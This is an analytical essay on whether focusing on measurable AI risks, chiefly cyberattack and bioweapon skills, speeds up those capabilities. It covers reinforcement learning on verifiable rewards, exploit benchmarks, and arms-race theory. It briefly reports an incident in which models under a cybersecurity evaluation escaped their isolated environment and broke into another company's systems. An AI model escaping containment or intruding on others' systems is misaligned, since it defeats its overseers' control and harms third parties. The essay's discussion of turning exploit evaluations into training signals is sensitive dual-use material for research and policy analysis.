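# Does prioritising measurable AI risks speed up the capabilities behind them?

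## The claim, its terms and how it could be tested

Companies that develop advanced AI systems test them for a few dangerous skills before release. Most of this testing, and much of what governments do about catastrophic AI risk, concerns cyberattacks and biology that could be used in a weapon. The tests are meant to give developers early warning. If a developer finds that its model is good at hacking, for example, it can add safeguards before anyone outside the company uses the model.

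The same attention may also help produce the skill. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built mainly for writing software. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the company's first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity capability. It was also the first that OpenAI had directly trained to find software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an intruder could misuse. OpenAI presented the work as help for defenders, who must find such flaws to repair them, and committed $10 million in usage credits to cyber defence. The rating was a precaution, since the company had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish. It is also unclear whether the training led to the rating, because OpenAI had already seen its models improve at security tasks over the preceding months.

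The general claim is that prioritising measurable risks brings the feared capabilities forward. The narrowest version is that a particular piece of safety-minded work, such as training a model to find software flaws, makes that model better at attacking. A broader version is that AI systems in general acquire dangerous skills sooner because so many developers, funders and governments concentrate on the same few risks. Some would add that attackers gain more from this than defenders do, which is a claim about the offence-defence balance. Someone may accept that defensive training makes a model better at hacking and still expect defenders to benefit more, because they can run the model on their own code before an attacker does.

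### How models acquire a skill and how testers look for it

A language model is a program that predicts how text continues. Repeated predictions let it write prose, computer code or commands for another machine to run. Development starts with pretraining, in which engineers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well. That text normally includes code and scientific writing, so a model can pick up dangerous knowledge without anyone intending it to.

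Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts, and training makes similar behaviour more likely. When a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, developers have a verifiable reward and can train at great scale without human judges. This works much better for software, where a program either passes its checks or fails them, than for growing a virus in a laboratory. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says cyber threats have matured faster than others partly because training favours skills that are easy to validate and hacking happens entirely online.

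Targeted training aims to improve a model in one domain, such as finding software flaws. A general capability gain is an overall improvement in coding, reasoning or autonomy. It can raise hacking skill as a by-product, since a model that reads code more accurately will notice more of the mistakes in it.

A software vulnerability does no damage until somebody develops an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. The software's maintainers fix the flaw with a patch, a correction they send to users. Attackers and defenders both start by finding the flaw, so vulnerability discovery is a standard example of dual use.

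To compare models, testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many cyber benchmarks are capture-the-flag exercises. The organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a deliberately weak system, and producing it proves that someone broke in. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a version in which the model gets a Linux computer with common attack tools and sixteen attempts at each challenge. OpenAI also tested whether the model could exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code, and whether it could carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. The company considers success on all of these tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted paths and the simulated network has no defenders to notice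 an intruder.

A capability evaluation of this kind also depends on elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available tools. Even then, they treat the result as a lower bound on what an attacker might achieve. Careful testing therefore requires people to become good at drawing out the dangerous capabilities they are testing for.

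### Which risks get priority

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. One element the policies share is the capability threshold, a level of skill at which a model would pose severe risk and need new precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out four such thresholds, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current in December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar structure. According to the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, its latest revision merged the categories of machine-learning research and misalignment (a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) places cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons under misuse. *Google raises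 security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026) adds manipulation to those two.

European rules have produced a slightly different list. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices align with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and with a California law.

| Document | Risks covered |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
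| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN; cybersecurity; manipulation; misalignment together with machine-learning research |
| OpenAI, governance framework aligned with the EU code, May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

OpenAI puts a risk on its list only if it is measurable, which means that testers can build evaluations that closely track the potential for harm. The risk must also be plausible, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Nuclear and radiological weapons did not qualify in 2025, so OpenAI moved them to a list of "research categories", where work on better tests continues. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified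 setting, and that fissile material is difficult to obtain. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether, saying that it did not fit the criteria and needed society-wide remedies. Anthropic applies similar reasoning within a category. Its threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons, but for now it evaluates only AI research, partly because that domain is "more tractable to assess".

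A risk's priority does not always match how easily it can be tested. These documents include misalignment and loss of control, although tests for them are much less settled than tests for hacking. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber attack, yet concern about hacking contributed to the company's decision in November 2026 to delay a model.

Gradual loss of human influence, by contrast, has no accepted test that a developer could run on a model before release. Suppose firms, governments and households hand more and more decisions to AI systems, each time because it is convenient, until people have little say over the outcome. No single model would cross a threshold, and the damage would appear in institutions over many years. The worry has prominent backers. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman make human control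 a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But the slow version of the risk would have difficulty meeting OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable.

### Earlier than what?

Acceleration is how much earlier models reach some level of skill because of the attention given to a risk. Let T be the date on which they reach it, and T₀ the date on which they would have reached it without that attention. The acceleration is T₀ − T, and a negative value means the attention caused a delay. If models reached a certain level of vulnerability discovery in February and would otherwise have reached it in August, the acceleration is six months. Nobody can observe T₀, so every estimate has to use a substitute for it.

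The imagined alternative could be a world in which developers ignored catastrophic risk, or one in which they spent the same effort on risks that are harder to measure. A claim about the priority given to measurable risks calls for the second comparison. Comparing trained and untrained models reveals little about where the effort would have gone instead. Commercial motives complicate both alternatives, because a company that wants to sell a skill may well have developed it without any worry about its misuse. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI called its priority categories dual-use and said that early work on measurement and safeguards would let it safely gain the benefits it expected from them.

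It also matters whether the skill, its spread to attackers or actual harm arrives early. A skill can improve inside a model that no outsider can use. Its spread to attackers depends on whether the model is released or stolen, whether rivals catch up and how well safeguards hold. According to CSIS, an attacker needs expertise, money, materials and access, and AI supplies some of them. A model can give sound laboratory guidance without supplying the biological materials, or write propaganda for someone who has no audience. Researchers measure part of the gap between skill and harm as uplift, which is how much better people perform when they have the AI system. A more skilled model may also reduce harm if defenders use it to patch their systems first.

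### Routes towards acceleration, and one away from it

Attention to a risk could speed up the capability behind it in four ways. Tests can become training signals, because an automatic check that a model has broken into a system can also serve as the reward for learning to do so. Developers can train models for defence, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, and so give them skills that work equally well in attack. A widely discussed risk can attract money and talent, so that more people work on the underlying skill. Researchers can publish findings that attackers then use, and even expressing concern publicly may alert attackers to a threat they had overlooked (an "attention hazard").

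Attention to a risk can also lead developers to remove or restrict the skill behind it. They may filter dangerous material out of the training data, teach a model to refuse, withhold it from the public or postpone its training. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run remained on hold. The causes were preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the level above High, and an incident in July. In that incident, models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The episode offers evidence for both sides of the question, because a test of hacking skill led to a real intrusion, which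 then slowed training.

Other developers have held models back too. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that Google would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Accounts of Anthropic's six-week delay in November differ on whether it applied to release or training. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a later release, to allow for stronger safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported a delay to training. Only a delay to training would hold back the skill itself, because a later release just slows its spread.

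In its framework, OpenAI favours measures of the former kind because it believes that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. The August pause did not keep Astra below the Critical line either. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

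### Why timing proves little

Cyber capability rose steeply while developers gave it more and more attention, but they may have done so because the capability was rising. OpenAI's record fits that reading, since at least some of its testing followed gains in capability. It introduced its imitation network in April 2025, replaced easy capture-the-flag challenges with harder ones in July, and kept adding network scenarios over the following months. By the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, it had stopped reporting results below professional level, in part because models had become so much better.

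A common cause may also explain the correlation between attention and progress. Skills that a computer can check are easier to train and to test, so measurable categories might advance fastest even if nobody worried about them.

Theory can show that a route is possible and when it would operate, but not how large the effect is. Training experiments come closest to observing T₀. A researcher trains one copy of a model on security tasks, leaves another copy alone and attributes the difference in hacking skill to the training. Such an experiment cannot show whether a company would have run the same training for commercial reasons. Comparisons of released models cover systems people actually use, but successive versions differ in many ways at once. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, had vulnerability training but also combined the strengths of two predecessors, and OpenAI's launch page and system card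 give different impressions of whether its capture-the-flag performance improved.

Laboratory trials in biology can randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so they measure uplift well, but they cannot show why the model had its knowledge in the first place. Observing AI in use gives the most direct evidence of spread and harm. However, attackers hide their methods, and a jump in the number of known flaws may only mean that defenders are searching harder. Statistical studies of older security tools can draw on many more cases, including some in which a tool or flaw became public for reasons unrelated to attackers' skill, which helps with reverse causation. But conventional tools differ from general-purpose models, so the findings may not carry over. Historical cases of weapons and defence programmes let a reader follow the whole chain from alarm to funding to a new capability. There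 are few such cases, and writers tend to pick the ones that went wrong, so they can show how fear feeds an arms programme but are weaker evidence of how often this happens.

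## Theory: how a measure of a risk can become a training target

A test of a dangerous skill and a training exercise for that skill need almost the same things: tasks, an environment in which to attempt them, and a reliable way to tell success from failure. If testing speeds up a capability directly, this overlap is the most likely reason.

### From many attempts to a better model

In reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, a model might make dozens of attempts to repair the same faulty program. The attempts differ because the model generates its words partly at random. A computer runs each attempt and records 1 for success or 0 for failure, and these scores determine how training changes the model.

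*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) dates the current era of this training to R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1's training compared each attempt with the others at the same task. If r is the reward for one attempt and m is the average for the group, the attempt influences the model in proportion to r − m. With one success in 64 attempts, m is 1/64, so the success has a weight of 63/64 and each failure a weight of −1/64. If every attempt fails, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. DeepSeek also used a simpler method, in which engineers save the good attempts and train the model to imitate them.

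Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a certain kind of task, and engineers allow it 64 attempts at each task. The chance that all 64 fail is 0.98^64, or about 27%, so the chance of at least one success is about 73%. The average is 64 × 0.02 = 1.28 successes per task. Over 1,000 such tasks, the engineers collect about 1,280 records of successful attempts to learn from, drawn from roughly 725 of the tasks. Someone who watched only five attempts at one task would see no successes about 90% of the time, and might reasonably conclude that the model lacked the skill.

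The number of successful attempts depends heavily on the starting success rate. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the same 64,000 attempts produce about six successes. Successes can also be concentrated in the easier tasks. If the model succeeds 4% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, the total is still about 1,280, but it comes from only about 460 tasks, and the model gets no successful practice on the hard half. The method therefore strengthens skills that a model already shows occasionally. Better general coding and reasoning may well produce those first successes, which makes it hard to credit the final skill to security training alone.

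Developers now do this on a very large scale. Lambert estimates that current practice involves about a million environments, each made up of a task, a workspace and an automatic check. The biggest runs use more than 10,000 processors for weeks, and on balance reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining.

### A cyber evaluation with every part in place

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working exploit. Its tasks come from 41 patched flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable software, the patch, a short description and a programmer's usual tools. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

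The benchmark has 16 graded steps in five tiers, which run from reaching the faulty code to taking control of the program. The model can submit its work for grading as often as it likes. After each submission, the grader reports which steps the work achieved, and the model keeps credit for every step it has achieved at least once. Lee and Brumley call the resulting list of ones and zeros the episode's "reward", a term from reinforcement learning.

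The grading is automated, with no person or AI model judging the work. The grader runs the work on clean copies of the software, changes certain hidden values between rounds and gives credit only if the results of all three rounds match. Grading usually takes a few seconds at most. Lee and Brumley also blocked two forms of cheating found in early prototypes. Testers need such protection to get an accurate score, but trainers need it even more because training would reinforce any trick that earned the reward.

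The graded steps would also help someone training a model. If scoring is pass-or-fail, a model that never completes an exploit always scores zero and learns nothing. With 16 steps, it gets some reward for the first step it completes, and training can build on that.

Lee and Brumley used ExploitBench only to measure models. To train on it, a developer would need to add its usual method of updating a model, and probably more tasks, since a model trained on 41 flaws in one program might learn little beyond those flaws. The developer could build more tasks with Lee and Brumley's script, which assembles the software for a new task from a flaw's public record, or take them from two other benchmarks, ExploitGym and CyberGym, which contain 898 and 1,507 real flaws. A large company could afford the training. Lee and Brumley recorded an average cost of about $51 per attempt for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so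 the 64,000 attempts in the worked example would cost about $3.3 million. For Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, they would cost about $13 million. A developer running its own model would presumably pay less.

ExploitBench cannot have produced the hacking skill of Mythos Preview, the strongest model it measured, because the benchmark appeared in May, after the model's release. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that when Anthropic released the model to selected partners in April, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to capture its abilities. If testing accelerated the model's hacking skill, the tests must have been older or private.

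Developers also have a reason to keep tests out of training, because a model's score on tasks it has trained on is a poor guide to how it would do on new ones. But they can write similar tasks and train on those instead. They can also use test scores to choose between versions of a model. If engineers try 20 versions of a training recipe and keep the one with the best hacking score, they have selected for hacking skill even though none of the versions trained on the test.

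Safety policies create some pressure the other way. A high score on a hacking test may take a model over a threshold in the policy that obliges the company to pay for safeguards or delay a release, whereas a high score on a commercial coding benchmark helps sell the model. A company that cared only about these consequences would avoid training its models to hack, but one that also wants to sell security products has to weigh them against the expected revenue.

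### What makes a skill easy to train

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) proposes that the easier it is to check a solution to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Its "verifier's law" adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei lists five conditions that make training easier, and ExploitBench meets them far better than laboratory biology does.

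| Wei's condition | ExploitBench | Growing a virus in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what counts as success | Yes | Mostly |
| A check takes seconds | Usually | No, often days or weeks |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes, given enough computers | Only as far as staff and equipment allow |
| The check closely follows real quality | Yes, for this one program | Less closely, since skill and materials vary |
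| Solutions can be ranked | Yes, by 16 steps | In part |

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, likewise considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI can learn to do well. He calls for an environment that lets a model start afresh, make many attempts and receive a reward (quoted in Willison, 2025), all of which ExploitBench provides.

Wei also explains that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or a thorough set of test cases for a programming problem. Building a capability evaluation is the same kind of work. If Wei is right, a team that devises an automatic check for a dangerous skill makes that skill easier to train, whatever the team intended.

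How much easier a new measure makes training depends on which automatic checks already existed. Capture-the-flag contests gave hackers one long before people worried about language models, so another cyber benchmark may add little. A new check could make more difference in biology, where good automatic checks are scarce. This would be rather awkward for the theory's supporters, because progress has been fastest in cyber, where risk-minded testers had the least to add.

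Wei's rule is a heuristic. He writes of proportionality but gives no unit for measuring how checkable a task is. His main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that most of them are easy to check. As he notes, however, hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so there are few failures for comparison. The rule also depends heavily on the condition that the task is "solvable", because a model that never succeeds cannot learn from even a perfect check, as the worked example shows.

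Some solutions take longer to check than to propose. Wei's example is a new diet, which anyone can describe in a sentence but researchers would need years to test. Alperen Keles, whose writing Wei recommends, observes that automatic tests cover only the facts somebody chose to write down, and that two people would write different tests for the same system. ExploitBench is also limited in this way. It covers exploit development in one well-known program when the flaw and its patch are already public, but not whether an attacker could choose a worthwhile target or remain unnoticed. A model trained on such a test would improve at the part of an attack the test covers, and perhaps only slightly at the rest.

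### A safety predictor in reverse

In an older case from chemistry, researchers turned a measure of toxicity, built to avoid harm, into a target within hours. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new medicines. Its software proposed molecules and predicted their properties. The scoring normally rewarded predicted medical activity and penalised predicted toxicity. A security conference had asked the company to speak about misuse, so the researchers changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it.

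Tech Brew (2022) reported that the system took under six hours to design 40,000 molecules that scored within the researchers' chosen threshold. They included known nerve agents and new molecules that the software predicted to be even more toxic. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the exercise closely resembled the company's everyday work.

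Urbina and colleagues described their results as virtual and only potentially toxic. They did not make the compounds or examine whether anyone could. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and said the world already had enough chemical warfare agents. His objection is about how much danger the list added, and does not challenge the narrower finding that a predictor of harm can guide a search for harm.

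The chemical software used a weaker check than ExploitBench, which runs the exploit and observes what happens. The software only estimated toxicity from earlier data. A search for high estimates tends to favour designs whose toxicity is overestimated, so some of the 40,000 designs were probably less toxic than predicted. The toxicity models also came from ordinary drug development, and attention to misuse contributed the idea of reversing them to seek toxicity. The experiment is therefore better evidence of dual use than of a risk programme creating a capability that industry lacked.

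### Most cyber tests measure attack

If tests can become targets, the skills they cover matter. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks in June to chart progress over time. Only one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, was explicitly about defence. Most of the others measured how well a model could build exploits or break into a practice system. One tested a neutral skill, translating plain English into computer commands.

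Attack is easier to check than defence because one successful break-in proves that an attack works, while no finite set of trials can prove that a defence holds against every method an intruder might try. Testers can still score parts of defence automatically. In CTI-REALM, a model reads reports about attackers' behaviour, writes rules for spotting that behaviour in computer records, and gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well the rules work. Like ExploitBench, CTI-REALM calls this score a "reward". BountyBench, which Lee and Brumley mention but Epoch AI did not include, has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws. The imbalance between attack and defence therefore partly reflects which tests people chose to build.

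Epoch AI's collection does not include every benchmark, and some of the attacking skills it covers also help defenders. A model that can build an exploit for a suspected flaw can show that the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, which saves maintainers time. But if developers trained on the benchmarks as they stand, models would get far more practice at breaking into systems than at watching over them.

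Companies publicise these scores. Epoch AI took some of its figures from Anthropic's launch post for Mythos 5, and others from OpenAI's system cards and from safety reports by Meta and Google. A launch post is partly meant to attract customers, so a hacking score in one is partly a selling point. In the safety documents, the companies present similar numbers as warnings. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use scores in both ways. They report that Mythos Preview outperformed every other model they compared it with on three exploit benchmarks, and they present this as evidence that attacks will soon require much less expertise. None of this shows whether buyers cared about the scores, or whether Anthropic trained the model to raise them.

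The same team calls for more benchmarks of this kind, covering more types of flaw and more stages of an attack. Anthropic also published the tasks and software for SCONE-bench, which it had developed with outside researchers. That benchmark scores a model by how much simulated money it can steal from the automated contracts that hold funds on a blockchain. The score would make a convenient training signal, since a model could be rewarded for each extra dollar it steals. Once models reach the top of one benchmark, testers need a harder one to learn anything, and developers can then train models on the harder tasks.

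### Is measurement a form of capability work?

People who worry about AI risk have disagreed for years over whether to publish measurements of AI capabilities. The case against is that accurate information may persuade people who had underestimated AI to invest more in it, and that good evaluations may help researchers make progress. Christiano (2023), the best-known critic of this case, accepts both points in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He still argues for sharing tasks, test results and details of agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks on their own. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times the harm from acceleration.

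Paul Christiano defended the work of an evaluation team that he disclosed he had helped set up. He argued that developers already have a good feel for what their models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders such as governments. He added that a developer that underestimates its model may neglect to protect it from theft. He also argued that progress depends on computing power, money and talent, and he thought recent gains had come mainly from scale rather than from a detailed understanding of what models did badly.

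He also doubted that acceleration was as harmful as it seemed. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, because the easy improvements would already have been made. He valued an extra day in the later period, with powerful systems to study, at about two days now, so the half day gained would offset the day lost. His range for the later slowdown was 0 to 0.9 days, which puts the net result anywhere from a full day's loss to a gain worth 0.8 days. He made clear that these numbers were guesses, and whether acceleration is a net loss or a net gain depends on them.

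Parts of Christiano's argument are out of date. When he wrote, developers improved models mainly by making them larger, and researchers used published tests to decide what to work on. Now that reinforcement learning takes more computing power than pretraining, developers can also use a published test as training material if it can be scored automatically. Christiano also favoured agents built from steps that people could read and approve, and thought that understanding such agents would have little relevance to systems trained end to end on results. Developers have since moved towards training systems end to end on results.

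His point about outsiders is also less reassuring for cyber attacks, because the outsiders who learn from a hacking benchmark include criminals deciding which model to use. He was mainly concerned with AI systems taking control from people, and for that risk better-informed outsiders are mostly an advantage.

Defenders of evaluation can reply that public tests are a tiny share of what developers train on. ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyberGym together have about 2,450 tasks, about 0.25% of Lambert's million environments, and a company that wants more can make its own. This is a good argument against a large effect on the leading developers, but it is weaker for smaller developers that lack security experts. The count also doesn't measure quality, and a carefully protected exploit task is worth more than a routine coding exercise.

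The benefits of measuring are also easier to show than they were in 2023. OpenAI paused training in August because of preliminary evidence of what its coming model could do. Cheng and colleagues cite Mythos Preview's skill at exploits as one of the main reasons Anthropic limited its release. That decision rested on internal testing, so it is much stronger evidence for measuring capabilities than for publishing the results. Governments and smaller companies cannot use results that stay inside a laboratory. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has asked for more demanding tests because many safety commitments take effect only when a model reaches a given level of capability.

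Testers can publish some of their material and withhold the rest. In 2023 the team that Christiano had helped set up described its work on two leading models without releasing the full transcripts or the design of its agents. Christiano thought it should eventually share considerably more. Lee and Brumley released their code, their tasks and the transcripts of publicly available models, but withheld the transcripts of Mythos Preview, which had completed far more exploits than any other model. The withheld transcripts are probably the most useful training material the project produced, since a developer can train one model to imitate another's successful attempts.

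### Redactions and a proposed speed limit

In November 2026 Anthropic treated evidence about AI progress as something that could itself speed up progress. METR, the independent evaluator that grew out of the team Christiano defended, had examined how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The company had the right to remove non-public information from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

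That shows what Anthropic believes, or at least the reason it was prepared to give. A company protecting ordinary trade secrets might well have given the same reason. The assessment also concerned research speed, not hacking, and the redacted evidence may have revealed methods as well as measurements. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but the detail stayed private, so outsiders have to take much of the verdict on trust.

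Later that month OpenAI made the opposite choice with a different measurement, and published how well its successive models predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports their perplexity and proposes it as a shared basis for safety standards. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word of an N-word text, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Developers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

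Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that publication put OpenAI at a real disadvantage and welcomed perplexity as one useful measure. Outsiders could learn a lot from the data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A result like that might persuade a government to act or a rival to invest, the two responses that Christiano had tried to weigh against each other.

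Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits and not cross one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses what that stage adds. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Kaplan feared that laboratories would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, despite the problems it creates for alignment. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

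OpenAI's models show how much capability could still rise under the limit. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as that of the best such models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If this held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

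A cap on perplexity would thus slow progress in text prediction, which perplexity measures, and push effort towards reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which automatic checks matter most. If Wei's conditions are right, hacking would be among the skills that improved as a result. Nobody has tested this, and the effect would depend heavily on whether developers also agreed to limit reinforcement learning.

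## Theory: arms races and the balance between attack and defence

Developers may also improve AI's hacking skill because they fear how others will use it. A government that expects a rival to use AI for espionage has a reason to build its own capability, and a company that expects criminals to obtain good hacking models has a reason to give defenders one first. Arms race theories describe how one side's preparations affect the other's, while theories of the offence-defence balance concern who gains when both sides improve.

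### Richardson's two rivals

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations about the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His best-known model describes two rival countries with arms levels x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which the first country's arms grow. The term ky is its reaction to the rival's arms, and k is larger for a more nervous country. The term −ax represents how much the cost of its existing arms slows that growth. The constant g represents grievances that don't depend on the rival's arms, and goodwill makes it negative. The second equation describes the rival in the same way, with its own constants l, b and h.

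Both rates are zero, and arms stop changing, when x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). The countries settle at that point if ab > kl, meaning that cost restrains them more than their reactions to each other push them to arm. If kl is larger than ab, an increase by one country leads its rival to arm, which leads the first country to make a still larger increase, and two countries with grievances arm without limit.

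Take a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1. Both countries settle at 2. If only the first country becomes more worried, so that g rises to 2, it settles at about 3.3 and its rival at about 2.7. The rival arms more because its neighbour is better armed, although its own grievance has not changed. If the rival had stayed at 2, the first country would have stopped at 3, so the last third of a unit comes from the two countries reacting to each other. Stronger reactions magnify the effect. With k = l = 0.9, the countries start at 10, and the same rise in g takes them to about 15.3 and 14.7.

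To apply the model to AI, suppose that x and y are the hacking capabilities of two countries' AI systems. Official concern about cyber attack could raise g. A public benchmark could raise k, because a government can react to a rival's progress sooner if it can see a score. The same concern could also raise a, the drag, if it leads to expensive safeguards or to pauses like OpenAI's in August. If only the first country's a rises from 1 to 1.5 in the original example, that country settles at 1.2 and its rival, which has adopted no safeguards, comes down to 1.6. Concern about a risk can therefore speed up a capability or slow it down, depending on which constants it changes most.

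Military history gives Richardson's model limited support. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) reports that Richardson saw the exponential growth of European military spending from 1908 to 1914 as evidence for the model, but also noted that other conflicts had begun without an arms race. Later surveys found little sign that rivals respond to each other's spending in a stable way. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

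Smith also explains that two countries' spending can grow together without rivalry, for example because of pressure from their own arms industries or because both fear a third country. For AI companies, the obvious equivalent is customer demand. Two companies that sell security products might improve their models' hacking skill at a similar pace even if neither paid attention to the other, and a graph of their progress would look much like an arms race.

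According to Smith, Richardson wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (Richardson, 1951) returns to a fuller pair of equations that he had published in 1939, though he warned that the whole treatment was a caricature. These equations include terms for submission, because countries arm partly to intimidate their enemies. A company that falls far behind in AI might likewise give up the race, which the simpler equations do not allow for.

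### Telling defence from offence

Richardson's model takes each country's level of nervousness as given. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines the conditions that make rivals more or less threatening to each other. A security dilemma exists when the steps that make one country safer make others less safe, even if none of them wants a war. Britain, for instance, needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

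The severity of the dilemma depends on whether other countries can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis judged the advantage partly by asking whether a country must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset a dollar spent on attack. Together, the two variables produce four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
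|---|---|---|
| Defence looks like attack | Most dangerous, since countries can protect themselves only by threatening others | A dilemma remains, but peaceful countries can often all be reasonably safe |
| Defence looks different | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; preparations for it give some warning | Safest |

Vulnerability discovery belongs in the upper row, because a government that watches a rival train a model to find flaws cannot tell whether the rival means to repair them or use them. Later steps are easier to classify. A patch resembles a fortification, Jervis's most obvious example of a defence. It keeps intruders out and cannot itself break into anything, although it may show attackers where unpatched copies are weak. An exploit is mainly useful for attack, even if defenders sometimes build one to prove that a flaw is real. Jervis accepted that many weapons serve both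 purposes, but thought observers could often judge which use predominates.

People's behaviour can show whether they intend a tool for attack or defence, even when the tool does not. Someone who reports a software flaw to the maintainers gives up much of the flaw's value for attack, so regular reporting is reasonable evidence of defensive intent. It is not conclusive, because aggressors also need defences. A government could report flaws in the software its own ministries use and keep quiet about flaws in the software a rival uses.

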